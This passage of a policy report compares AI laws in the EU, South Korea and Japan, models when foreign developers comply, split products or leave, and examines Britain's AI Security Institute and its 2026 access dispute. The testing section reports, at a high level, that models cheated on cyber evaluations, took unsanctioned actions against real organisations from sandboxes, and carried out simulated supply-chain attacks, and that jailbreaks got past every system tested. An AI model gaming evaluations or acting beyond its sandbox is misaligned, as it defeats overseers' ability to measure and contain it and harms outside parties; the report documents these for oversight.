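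Staffing may limit the EU AI Office's enforcement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the campaign group Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, but outside advisers can't replace full-time investigators.

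The Act also regulates "high-risk" uses of AI in sensitive fields, whoever built the underlying model. The 2026 amendments postponed most of those rules to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. The EU has therefore begun to enforce its rules for model developers well before most of its rules for high-risk uses.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's Act took effect on 22 January 2026 together with a decree that fills in the details, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act both promotes and regulates the AI industry. Its rules cover "high-performance" AI, "high-impact" AI in ten sensitive sectors, and generative AI, which companies must label.

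Only the high-performance category depends on the model itself. To qualify, a model must have used at least 10^26 operations in training (ten times the EU's threshold), be among the most advanced of its time, and pose a severe risk. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore face the EU's stricter duties but none of South Korea's for high-performance AI. In September 2025 no model in the world met the Korean compute threshold, according to The Asia Business Daily, though the government expected some to do so soon.

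Companies responsible for high-performance AI must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. A draft notice described by the law firm Baker Botts would also require them to manage incidents and submit their results. For high-impact AI, companies need a plan to protect users, a way for people to intervene and records of their safety measures, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). They must also try to assess the effects on fundamental rights. A system can fall into both categories, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes.

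The Act places these duties on "AI business operators", which include both developers and companies that build services on their models. The law firm ZwillGen found that the Act gives little detail on which duties bind which operators, leaving much of that to the decree and guidelines. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative. According to Mondaq, the draft decree set the threshold at total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $700 million), AI revenue of 10 billion won or a million daily Korean users.

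The penalties are small. The ministry first orders a company to correct a breach and can fine it only if it ignores the order. According to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*, the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300, and there are no criminal penalties. Such a fine would matter little to a large developer, though it might still comply to protect its reputation or its relations with the ministry.

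South Korea is also giving companies time to adapt. Its science ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised flexible enforcement (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). In January 2026, Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that the government planned at least a year without investigations or sanctions and had set up a help desk instead. Under that plan, the first penalties could not come before January 2027.

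*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that the Act's definitions cover ordinary software and that the Act burdens companies with paperwork instead of judging how well their systems perform. The low fines and the grace period make this burden lighter than the Act's text suggests, and the three-part test exempts most developers from the duties for high-performance AI.

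A bigger weakness is that neither the Act nor its decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. Schwab and colleagues found only one Korean reporting rule, which is voluntary guidance for financial companies. The draft notice for high-performance AI may close part of this gap.

### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. It covers AI research, development and use in general, with no compute threshold and no separate category for general-purpose models. Most of it concerns the government's own work. A headquarters led by the prime minister coordinates policy, and the cabinet adopts a national AI plan. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government measures, but the Act sets no fine for those that don't. If AI harms people's rights, officials can investigate and offer guidance.

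Officials therefore cannot penalize a developer under the Act. Schwab and colleagues found no binding Japanese rule on general-purpose AI, although Japan's guidance and strategy cover all four areas they examined.

Japan's rules for public purchasing have more practical force. Under a June 2026 guideline, companies that sell generative AI to the government must complete check sheets on testing and conformity. Officials verify a system before release and again after a major update to its model. Developers that want public contracts have good reason to comply, but those that sell only to private customers can ignore the guideline.

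Japanese companies may also comply out of custom. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies treat ministry guidance as an order, and gave the security screening of telecoms suppliers as an example. If so, Japan's system is stricter than its laws suggest. But this is one person's account, and a Japanese telecoms company that deals with its ministry regularly has more reason to obey than an AI developer in San Francisco.

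### Gaps a government can close alone

Countries disagree about which AI capabilities to ban, but many weaknesses in their existing rules are unrelated to that disagreement. Schwab and colleagues argue that a government can fix these weaknesses without waiting for an international agreement.

Reporting duties are the easiest rules to fix. A legislature can add the missing deadlines and penalties and require companies to send their risk assessments to the office that receives incident reports. South Korea could do this by amending its Act, but Canada and Switzerland would have to create reporting duties from scratch.

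Of the 39 absolute bans in the sample, 27 specify no way to detect a breach. Rule-makers can add one later, as Dubai's financial free zone did. In 2023 it restricted the commercial use of certain AI systems that process personal data, and in 2026 it created a scheme for accredited bodies to certify those systems.

Governments can also give their evaluators' findings some legal effect. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Elsewhere, a law could give the evaluator its own powers or require an existing regulator to respond to its reports. The second option may be quicker, since nearly four in five of the sample's public bodies that govern AI existed before they took on that role.

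No country in the sample has an office that collects incidents across all developers and looks for patterns. If models from three companies failed in the same way, each company might report only its own case. One government could start a database of incidents in its own territory and share it with the EU's AI Office, which can demand information from developers and order a model off the European market. The partnership would give a smaller country access to powers it lacks, but the EU would probably set most of the priorities and methods.

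## Can one country's rules change what foreign developers do?

The European Union hosts few of the developers that its AI Act regulates. It can regulate foreign developers because they want European customers, and a smaller country would have to rely on the same motive. How much the rest of the world gains depends on whether developers change their models everywhere or only in the market that made the rule.

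The legal scholar Anu Bradford of Columbia University named the worldwide spread of European rules the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and developed the theory in a 2020 book. A familiar example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, parts of which many companies chose to apply to users outside Europe. Bradford argues that companies apply one jurisdiction's rule worldwide under five conditions:

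- The market is large enough that companies would rather obey than leave.
- The regulator has the staff, knowledge and powers to enforce the rule.
- The rule is stricter than those elsewhere. A company that obeys a looser rule has nothing to change in other markets.
- The rule applies to something that can't move away. Consumers stay where they live, whereas a bank can book a trade in another country.
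- The product is costly to split by market, so one version that meets the strictest rule is cheaper than several versions.

When companies choose to follow one country's rule in other markets too, the effect is called "de facto". When other legislatures copy the rule, it is called "de jure". The first can lead to the second, because a company that already bears the cost of complying has a reason to want its local competitors to do the same. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, distinguishes both effects from laws that explicitly cover foreign companies. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so a Californian developer that complies in Europe is only following the law. The de facto effect begins when the developer also changes what it sells in Brazil or Japan.

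### The five conditions and frontier AI

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to the Commission's first draft of the AI Act. They tentatively expected both kinds of effect for parts of the law. They were most confident about "high-risk" products, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers, which they estimated at 5% to 15% of the EU's AI market. Those forecasts remain untested because legislators postponed most of the high-risk rules in 2026. The draft had no special duties for general-purpose models, though Siegmann and Anderljung thought legislators might add some. Legislators later added them, and they are now in force.

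The EU easily meets the condition on market size. It has 450 million consumers and large public budgets (Christoph 2026, *The EU's Real AI Leverage*). South Korea has about a ninth as many people and Canada even fewer, so neither could expect foreign developers to respond the same way to an identical law.

The EU's regulatory capacity looks weaker than it did in 2022, when Siegmann and Anderljung rated it highly. The law firm Slaughter and May wrote in 2026 that many of the issues most important to AI providers remain unclear. Christoph adds that few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models. Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* treats the quality of a law as a precondition for its influence abroad, which is a problem for the understaffed AI Office. Most mid-sized countries have even less capacity, since their testing institutes can't act on what they find.

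The Act's strictness is harder to judge. It matters because a rule that requires little of developers spreads easily but may not change much of what they do. The think tank interface (2025) described the Act's duties on documentation, safety evaluation and risk assessment as the first binding ones in the world, but leading developers had already promised to do some of these things. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a draft of the EU's voluntary code with companies' existing practices and commitments. Where the two overlap, the law turns a promise into a duty without changing much in practice. It requires more of other companies. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, several had published no safety framework when the code appeared, and many of the documents that accompany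 new models left out safety evaluations. The code also requires qualified outside evaluators to test models, in addition to the developer's own tests.

The fourth condition holds for rules on sales because most AI users can't move. It would fail for a law that applied only to training within a country's borders, because developers can train elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung extend the condition to demand. If a rule makes a product more expensive or less useful and customers stop buying it, the market shrinks and the developer loses less by leaving. Customers who depend on a model will tolerate more of these drawbacks, which keeps the developer in the market. But they will also blame their government if the model disappears, so their dependence makes a strict rule harder for a small country to sustain.

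### Can a developer sell a different model in each country?

Most of the disagreement concerns the fifth condition. Joel Christoph's April 2026 essay *The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect*, as Schwab and colleagues summarise it, contrasts AI with data protection. To obey the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that collect and store personal data, and then had no economic reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. An AI developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and change only the documents that go with it, giving European customers full risk assessments and others the minimum their own law requires. Offering both versions costs little because the expensive part, the model, is the same.

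*Leveraging the EU AI Code of Practice for Global South AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2025) takes the opposite view. According to Schwab and colleagues, it argues that the code becomes the worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it, because the code's safety measures apply to the model itself rather than to the products built on it, and customising a model for each market would cost too much.

The two positions are closer than they appear, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models. Reducing their risks may eventually require changing the models themselves, and he thinks the EU could shape those changes if it specifies its demands early enough. Whether a country's rules change what foreign developers do also depends on the specific duty imposed.

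| Duty | Could a developer limit it to one market? |
|---|---|
| Filing a report with a regulator | Yes, cheaply |
| Reporting incidents | Yes, although the monitoring behind the reports may cover all users |
| Filtering dangerous requests and answers | Yes, by the customer's location |
| Training the model to refuse such requests | Only by maintaining a second version of the model |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Hardly, because the results hold for every copy of the model |
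| Protecting the model's parameters from theft | No, because a thief needs only one badly guarded copy |

Developers already sell the same model with different safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic sorted customers by how much it trusted them, but a developer could use similar methods to sort them by country. This supports Christoph's point about filters. Training a second set of refusals would cost more than using different filters, but much less than retraining the whole model.

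The code's security and testing requirements support Iradukunda's argument. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists protection of unreleased parameters and defences against insiders among the code's security measures, and a developer can't provide these for Europe alone. Before putting a model on the market, signatories must also send the AI Office a Model Report on its risks and safeguards, and someone has to run the tests that the report describes. If those tests show that the model can break into hospital networks, the developer will know that the copy it sells in Chile can do so too. It could still add a filter only in Europe, but it could no longer claim in other countries that it didn't know about the risk.

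Developers' paperwork can be useful to regulators in other countries if they can understand it. Christoph's February article proposes a standard summary for every Model Report, covering the version tested, the access evaluators had, their methods and the hazards they looked for. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the tests met its own standard without repeating them. Without a common format, he warns, the same compliance team could have to write five different packages.

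### When a developer would comply, split or leave

To see how market size and splitting interact, suppose a developer has $50 billion in annual revenue, 2% of it from one country. At a 40% margin, its $1 billion of sales there produces $400 million in profit. Leaving would cost the developer that profit each year, assuming the margin already deducts every cost it would save by leaving.

When a country passes a safety rule, a foreign developer can apply the rule worldwide, make a separate version for that country, or leave the market. It picks whichever option costs least. The cost of worldwide compliance includes any sales the developer loses elsewhere because its product is slower or more restricted. If losing 1% of worldwide sales would reduce its profit by $200 million, for example, that $200 million is part of the cost of applying the rule worldwide.

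Now suppose ten countries of the same size adopt an identical rule. Leaving all ten would cost a developer $4 billion a year, but it could serve them all with one separate version. For simplicity, the table uses the same cost for that version whether it serves one country or ten.

| Yearly cost of complying worldwide | Yearly cost of a separate version | One country | Ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|
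| $100 million | $150 million | Complies worldwide | Complies worldwide |
| $300 million | $150 million | Makes a separate version | Makes a separate version |
| $500 million | $600 million | Leaves | Complies worldwide |
| $1 billion | $600 million | Leaves | Makes a separate version |
| $5 billion | $4.5 billion | Leaves | Leaves |

Acting together lets the ten countries impose a rule ten times as costly before the developer leaves, but it doesn't force the developer to change its product elsewhere. If a separate version costs only $150 million, the developer will make one whether it faces one country or ten. The ten countries also need to adopt the same rule. If each wrote its own rule requiring a separate $600 million version, the developer would compare that cost with the $400 million each market is worth to it and leave all ten.

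The developer might also ignore the law. South Korea's maximum fine would cost it far less than any option in the table. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be $1.5 billion for this developer. If it saw a one-in-ten chance of paying that each year, breaking the law would cost it an expected $150 million a year. A single small country could set the same penalty, but the fine would exceed the developer's entire sales there, and the developer could leave rather than pay.

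A developer that leaves a country may also lose less than $400 million, because when computing power is short it can use the same chips to serve customers elsewhere. If it recovered three quarters of the lost profit that way, leaving would cost it only $100 million. But leaving gives its competitors a market, and the developer may find it hard to win those customers back.

### Withheld products and signed codes

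Technology companies sometimes withdraw or withhold products, though the clearest cases come from privacy, media and competition law. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later with new privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. It offered the form across the EU, so Italy's order also changed the service in other countries.

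Canada had less success with Meta. The country's Online News Act of 2023 requires large platforms to pay news publishers for content. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada. News brought Meta little revenue, and paying in Canada would have encouraged other countries to ask for payment too. An AI developer could likewise refuse a rule that costs little to follow, because complying might encourage other countries to make similar demands.

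In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU its Llama models that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation, and wrote the exclusion into the models' licence. Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones until spring 2025, citing the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. Both companies made these decisions before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply. The decisions show that companies will offer less for a time even in a market of 450 million people.

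The EU's code of practice met less resistance. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories. According to the World Internet Conference (2025), Mistral signed even though it had recently joined more than 50 business leaders, including those of ASML and Airbus, in asking for a two-year delay to the rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission offers signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways, but Meta refused to sign.

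Signatures are weak evidence of a Brussels effect because they don't show whether a company tests or protects its models better than it would have without the code, or whether it does so outside Europe. Better evidence would be a safeguard that a developer introduced for the AI Office and then kept for users everywhere, but no clear example has emerged so far.

### Few legislatures have copied the AI Act

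Siegmann and Anderljung described four ways an EU law could spread to other legislatures. Governments may copy it because they think it is good, the EU may promote it in international bodies, copying may be easier because companies already comply, or the EU may demand it in trade agreements. They expected the law to spread most easily among the EU's close trading partners. An early Brookings analysis was more sceptical, predicting a global impact but only a limited Brussels effect.

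So far the sceptics have been closer to the truth. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington, found that the Act had inspired few similar laws. It names Peru, which has two AI laws and seventeen bills along similar lines but little capacity to enforce them. CEPA says only Canada and Brazil were drafting comparable frameworks. Canada's bill died in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament, and Brazil's has not passed. South Korea has passed an AI law, but it wrote its own rules rather than copying the Act's.

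*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) concludes that the Act's influence abroad fits "experimentalist governance" better than Bradford's theory. In experimentalist governance, jurisdictions share broad aims, try different rules and learn from one another's results. South Korea fits that description because its legislators borrowed the idea of a compute threshold and changed the number. Developers then have to meet several similar but different laws, which gives them more reason to handle compliance separately in each country.

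### American pressure and Europe's delays

The US government can use trade to put pressure on countries whose rules it opposes. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada withdrew the tax within days. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. The Canadian dispute was about a tax, not AI safety, but the August threat was broad enough to cover a law on AI developers.

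Retaliation changes the calculation in the hypothetical. Suppose the country exports $100 billion of goods a year to the United States. An extra tariff of five percentage points would cost its exporters and their American customers up to $5 billion, more than twelve times the profit the developer has at stake. The developer would only need to persuade the US government to threaten the tariff. Ten countries acting together would be harder to punish, because tariffs on all of them would raise prices for more American buyers.

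It is uncertain whether such pressure caused the EU's own delays. *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* (2025), from the think tank Takshashila Institution, points to heavy lobbying by companies and member states, and to the EU's current desire to promote AI as the United States and China do. There were also practical reasons. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for technical standards in May 2023, but companies still didn't have the finished versions when the first deadlines arrived. World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind* concludes that public sources can't show how much each cause contributed. Whatever the causes, a company that expects another postponement has less reason to rebuild its products.

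The EU did not postpone enforcement of its rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can restrict or recall a model, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Bridging the Atlantic*. It has not yet restricted a leading American model, which is the step most likely to provoke the US government.

### Leicht's case against rules aimed at foreign developers

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that mid-sized countries should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI. He accepts that laws like the EU's formally regulate market entry, but argues that demanding entry conditions also regulate development because developers can't feasibly build wholly separate products for different markets. He expects Washington to treat such conditions as regulation of development.

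He expects such laws to fail as soon as they become burdensome, because a developer can then turn to the US administration for help. In his account, the GDPR succeeded because officials worked out its details before most politicians were paying attention, and companies had adapted by the time opposition grew. Heads of government now pay attention to AI, so each new law meets resistance earlier. He calls the code's safety chapter an effective way to implement the Act. But California's Senate Bill 53 already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and he doubts that the chapter adds enough to justify the effort.

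Leicht also thinks these laws do harm because American opponents can dismiss AI safety as a European import, and because a government that confronts Washington over frontier models uses up leverage it may need for its own economy or defence. He argues that safety advocates who call for such confrontation lose credibility with their own governments. He would rather they help those governments prepare for AI-enabled crime, job losses and conflict. If the EU can't regulate the models, he says, it will have to pay for defences, which would also benefit other countries.

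Most of the laws that Schwab and colleagues found concern how organisations use AI, so the record contains too few attempts by mid-sized countries to bind developers to show whether such attempts succeed. Defenders of the EU's approach reply that it may influence others by example. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the code's safety chapter may indicate what practices others will come to expect of frontier developers.

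Leicht wrote before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, and events since then partly contradict his prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before making them public. However, that reporting duty was easy to meet, and his prediction concerns more burdensome ones. His argument is also stronger against a single country than against the EU, because a single country has less to offer a developer and more to lose from a tariff. His claim about political damage in the United States is plausible, but he supports it with his own reading of American politics rather than with polls or votes.

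### Purchasing, liability and borrowed standards

A government can set conditions as a customer even if its market is small. Schwab and colleagues report that Leicht distinguishes two kinds of purchasing condition. In the first, the government asks every supplier for the same evidence, as in Japan's 2026 guideline. In the second, it favours domestic suppliers, which Leicht sees as a first step towards protectionism that would leave the country further behind. None of the documents in the survey includes the second kind.

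If the government in the hypothetical accounts for a tenth of the developer's sales in the country, public contracts bring in $40 million of profit a year. The developer would lose money by spending more than that to keep the contracts, so the government can't use them to demand a new model. It can ask for test results the developer has already prepared for the EU, which cost very little to send. It can also write the contract to require incident reporting and allow termination if the supplier fails to report. These conditions don't cover private customers unless large buyers such as banks and hospitals adopt the same terms.

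Under liability law, a court can order the company responsible for a harm to compensate the victims. The prospect of paying gives developers a reason to prevent harm, without the legislature having to specify which tests or filters they should use. If a developer expects a one-in-ten chance each year of paying $200 million in damages, it should be willing to spend up to $20 million a year to remove that risk. Damages depend on the size of the harm rather than the market, although a developer facing damages far above its local profit may leave.

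This works only if the law covers AI. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Japan's product liability law applies to physical goods, so someone harmed by a chatbot would normally need another legal basis. Victims also have to prove that the model caused the harm. In the hospital attack described earlier, they would have to show that the criminal used a particular model and that better safeguards would have stopped him. A legislature could help by requiring developers to keep and disclose the relevant records, or by presuming a defect if they refuse. Even if the victims win, they must ask a court abroad to enforce the judgment if the developer has no assets in the country.

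Adopting another jurisdiction's standard takes the least work for both the country and the developer. A country could require any developer that files a Model Report with the EU's AI Office to send it a copy, with the same deadlines for updates. The developer would have almost nothing new to write, so it would have little reason to leave or to make a separate version. The country would still need people who can understand the report and an agreement to keep its contents secret.

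Borrowing a whole law carries more risk. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) argues that copies of the GDPR imposed high costs on innovation in poorer countries and urges them not to repeat this with AI. ITIF generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, but a law written for the EU's institutions may well be a poor fit for a smaller administration. The borrowing country also takes on later changes it did not choose. Norway, which belongs to the European Economic Area but not the EU, adopts most single-market law without a vote on it.

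A country could instead copy the duties in California's law to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Most of the leading American developers already have to comply with that law, so this would add little to their costs. The US administration would also find it harder to portray such a rule as European interference, though it has opposed state AI laws too. The country would gain its own right to the information but would demand no more safety than California does.

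Governments outside the EU can also try to influence the standard before they adopt it. Siegmann and Anderljung advise them to take part when the EU drafts its rules. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code of practice with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other groups, according to the World Internet Conference. Christoph says the code is reviewed every two years, which would make 2027 the next opportunity to influence it.

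## How much influence does testing other countries' models give?

The European Union passed a law to get information from American developers, then waited two years for the power to enforce it. Britain moved faster by hiring people who could test the models and asking the developers for access. British officials have learned early what several of the world's most capable models can do, but they have no right to that information, and in September 2026 they stopped receiving some of it.

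### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month it hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave two reasons for testing models inside government: developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and only governments could test for national security risks, because such tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute, but he still warned Parliament that danger could come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

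The AI Security Institute is a research organisation within a ministry. It reports having £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Its leaders include former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, it is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. Its annual budget would still pay for only about two days of the computing power that Anthropic rents from xAI.

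No British law obliges a developer to hand over a model, so the institute relies on voluntary agreements, which have never covered every developer. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite promises made at Bletchley (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The MPs wanted the government to name the companies that refused. Access then improved, and by October 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a written answer to Parliament from Kanishka Narayan, now Britain's AI minister. But the government doesn't routinely disclose which models the institute has received, so outsiders can't work out how often developers refuse.

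### What the testers do

Testers begin with a specific danger, such as a model that can break into company networks. They build tasks that require the relevant skills, then give the model software tools and let it work alone in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems. They run each task several times, because a model that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. Other teams try to defeat a model's safeguards or check whether it acts against its user's wishes.

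The testers also read records of what the model did, because scores can mislead. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Sandboxes can also fail: the same month, the institute disclosed that models had taken unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. It has since changed its test security.

The best-known published result concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes testing that began with exercises in which the model had to find hidden text by exploiting a weakness in a computer system. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025.

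They then gave it a simulated company network and told it to take control. The attack had 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers along the way, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack machinery.

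The simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones. They had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but the institute couldn't tell how the model would fare against good defences. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes the evaluation as a warning that Mythos could hack into "previously secure critical infrastructure", which goes well beyond what the testers found.

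The result may also understate the model's ability, because the testers capped each attempt at 100 million tokens and performance was still improving at the cap. A newer version of Mythos later completed the industrial simulation in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

### From a test to a changed decision

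A test influences development most directly when the developer fixes what the testers find. In a written answer to Parliament in March 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) said that the AI Security Institute had found many vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic dealt with before release. He gave no figures and described no specific vulnerability. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* notes that the two companies published their own accounts of this work in September 2025. Those accounts make the evidence stronger than the institute's word alone, but all three organisations benefit from presenting the work as a success.

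Some indirect evidence also comes from the institute's search for "universal jailbreaks", which get round a model's safety rules in general rather than for one request. The time its testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet of advanced AI*, a release from Britain's technology ministry (DSIT). Developers strengthen their safeguards for their own reasons too, so the institute can't take credit for all of that improvement. Its testers still found a way past every system they tried.

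There is no clear public case of a developer delaying a release because of the institute's results. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* claims that the institute's findings help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", which could mean anything from a postponed launch to a longer list of warnings. Anthropic had already decided to restrict Mythos Preview when the institute published its evaluation of the model. The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. On 28 September, after the release, it reported that in simulations Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach their targets through software the targets trust. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI saw similar results before the launch, or whether it changed anything because of them.

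Publication has had a more visible effect on ministers. Eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the technology secretary and the security minister sent British business leaders an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They cited the institute's finding that the model was substantially better at attacking computer systems than any it had tested before. They asked company boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting, get a government-backed security certificate and join a free warning service.

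This is a documented case of a test modestly changing what ministers did. Kendall and Jarvis acknowledged that they were recommending the same precautions as for ordinary cyberattacks. They also overstated one finding, telling businesses that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every four months. The institute had measured the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete on their own, a distinction few readers of the letter would have known.

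Foreign officials and experts also use the institute's methods. In testimony for a hearing on 4 June, Meserole (2026) used results from the institute's simulated network as evidence of what AI agents can do. The institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. The British institute also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an answer to the House of Lords on the government's behalf, Lloyd (2026) said other countries had created institutes "in UK AISI's image". The government is praising its own work here, but the spread of the institute's methods may be the most durable part of its influence, because no company or foreign government can take back software and research that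 others already use.

### The dispute of September and October 2026

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* said the company had not given the model to the British institute, leaving it out of pre-release testing for the first time. British officials told the Financial Times they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported a more specific fear, that only Washington would review frontier models in future. The Trump administration had declined to publish its framework for AI security, so other governments would have had to trust reviews whose rules they couldn't read.

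Members of Parliament were already seeking answers from the institute. On 7 September Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that it had not confirmed a meeting requested almost two months earlier. He added that the date it finally proposed fell when MPs would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

De Zoete wrote to Byrne that month that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*. He added that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models before UK access* also quotes him as saying that the institute's relationships let it test models that represent "industry-wide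 capability jumps". That is a narrower claim than testing every important model, because a developer could release several versions between two such jumps without showing the institute any of them.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. A senior American official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure its own systems first and had applied this policy to "every new frontier model". If so, either US testers finished with Astra before the British began, or Astra was an exception.

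Access returned in October. On 12 October, Narayan announced that the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He had lobbied for the change, according to The Telegraph, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. He didn't list all the models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, and the only one he named was from Google, which the reported White House request hadn't covered. His announcement therefore didn't establish that Anthropic had handed over Mythos 5.1. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access to any other model.

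Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last. He replied that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", though he was confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models.

The institute needed consent from both the developer and the US government, and it could lose either one's consent without having done anything wrong. No critic in Washington is reported to have called its tests poor or its security lax. The quality of its work does not appear to have restored access either, since Narayan credited conversations between ministers and executives. A minister told the House of Lords that the institute had received both Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but this earlier access did not exempt Britain in June from the American ban on foreign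 users, which applied everywhere.

The interruption did less harm than a permanent loss would have. The institute can test a publicly released model as any customer can, but only after release, when the developer has less reason to change it. Restricted models such as Mythos 5.1 are harder to test because they may never go on sale. If the developer refuses access, a foreign government may learn what such a model can do only from the developer, the US government or an attack.

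### What smaller institutes can do

Other countries run testing institutes on much less money than Britain does. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, or about C$10 million a year, which is less than a tenth of the British institute's annual budget. Australia's institute started with A$29.9 million. Singapore placed its institute in a university, Japan in a public agency for information technology, and South Korea in a state electronics laboratory.

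Small budgets limit the number of tests and can also make a model look less capable than it is. A model often does better on a hard task when it can use more tokens. The British institute cautioned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If a Canadian team repeated the Mythos test with 10 million tokens per attempt instead of 100 million, it might see the model stop halfway through the network and wrongly conclude that companies were safe.

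A smaller institute can get more from its money by choosing narrower questions. France's institute advises evaluators to first identify which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then run a cheap version before paying for a thorough one. Singapore's institute has written about testing complete AI systems rather than models alone. This suits a country that buys its models abroad, because a model that performs well in a laboratory can still give wrong answers when a hospital connects it to old records in four languages. Testing for such errors requires access to the hospital more than to the developer.

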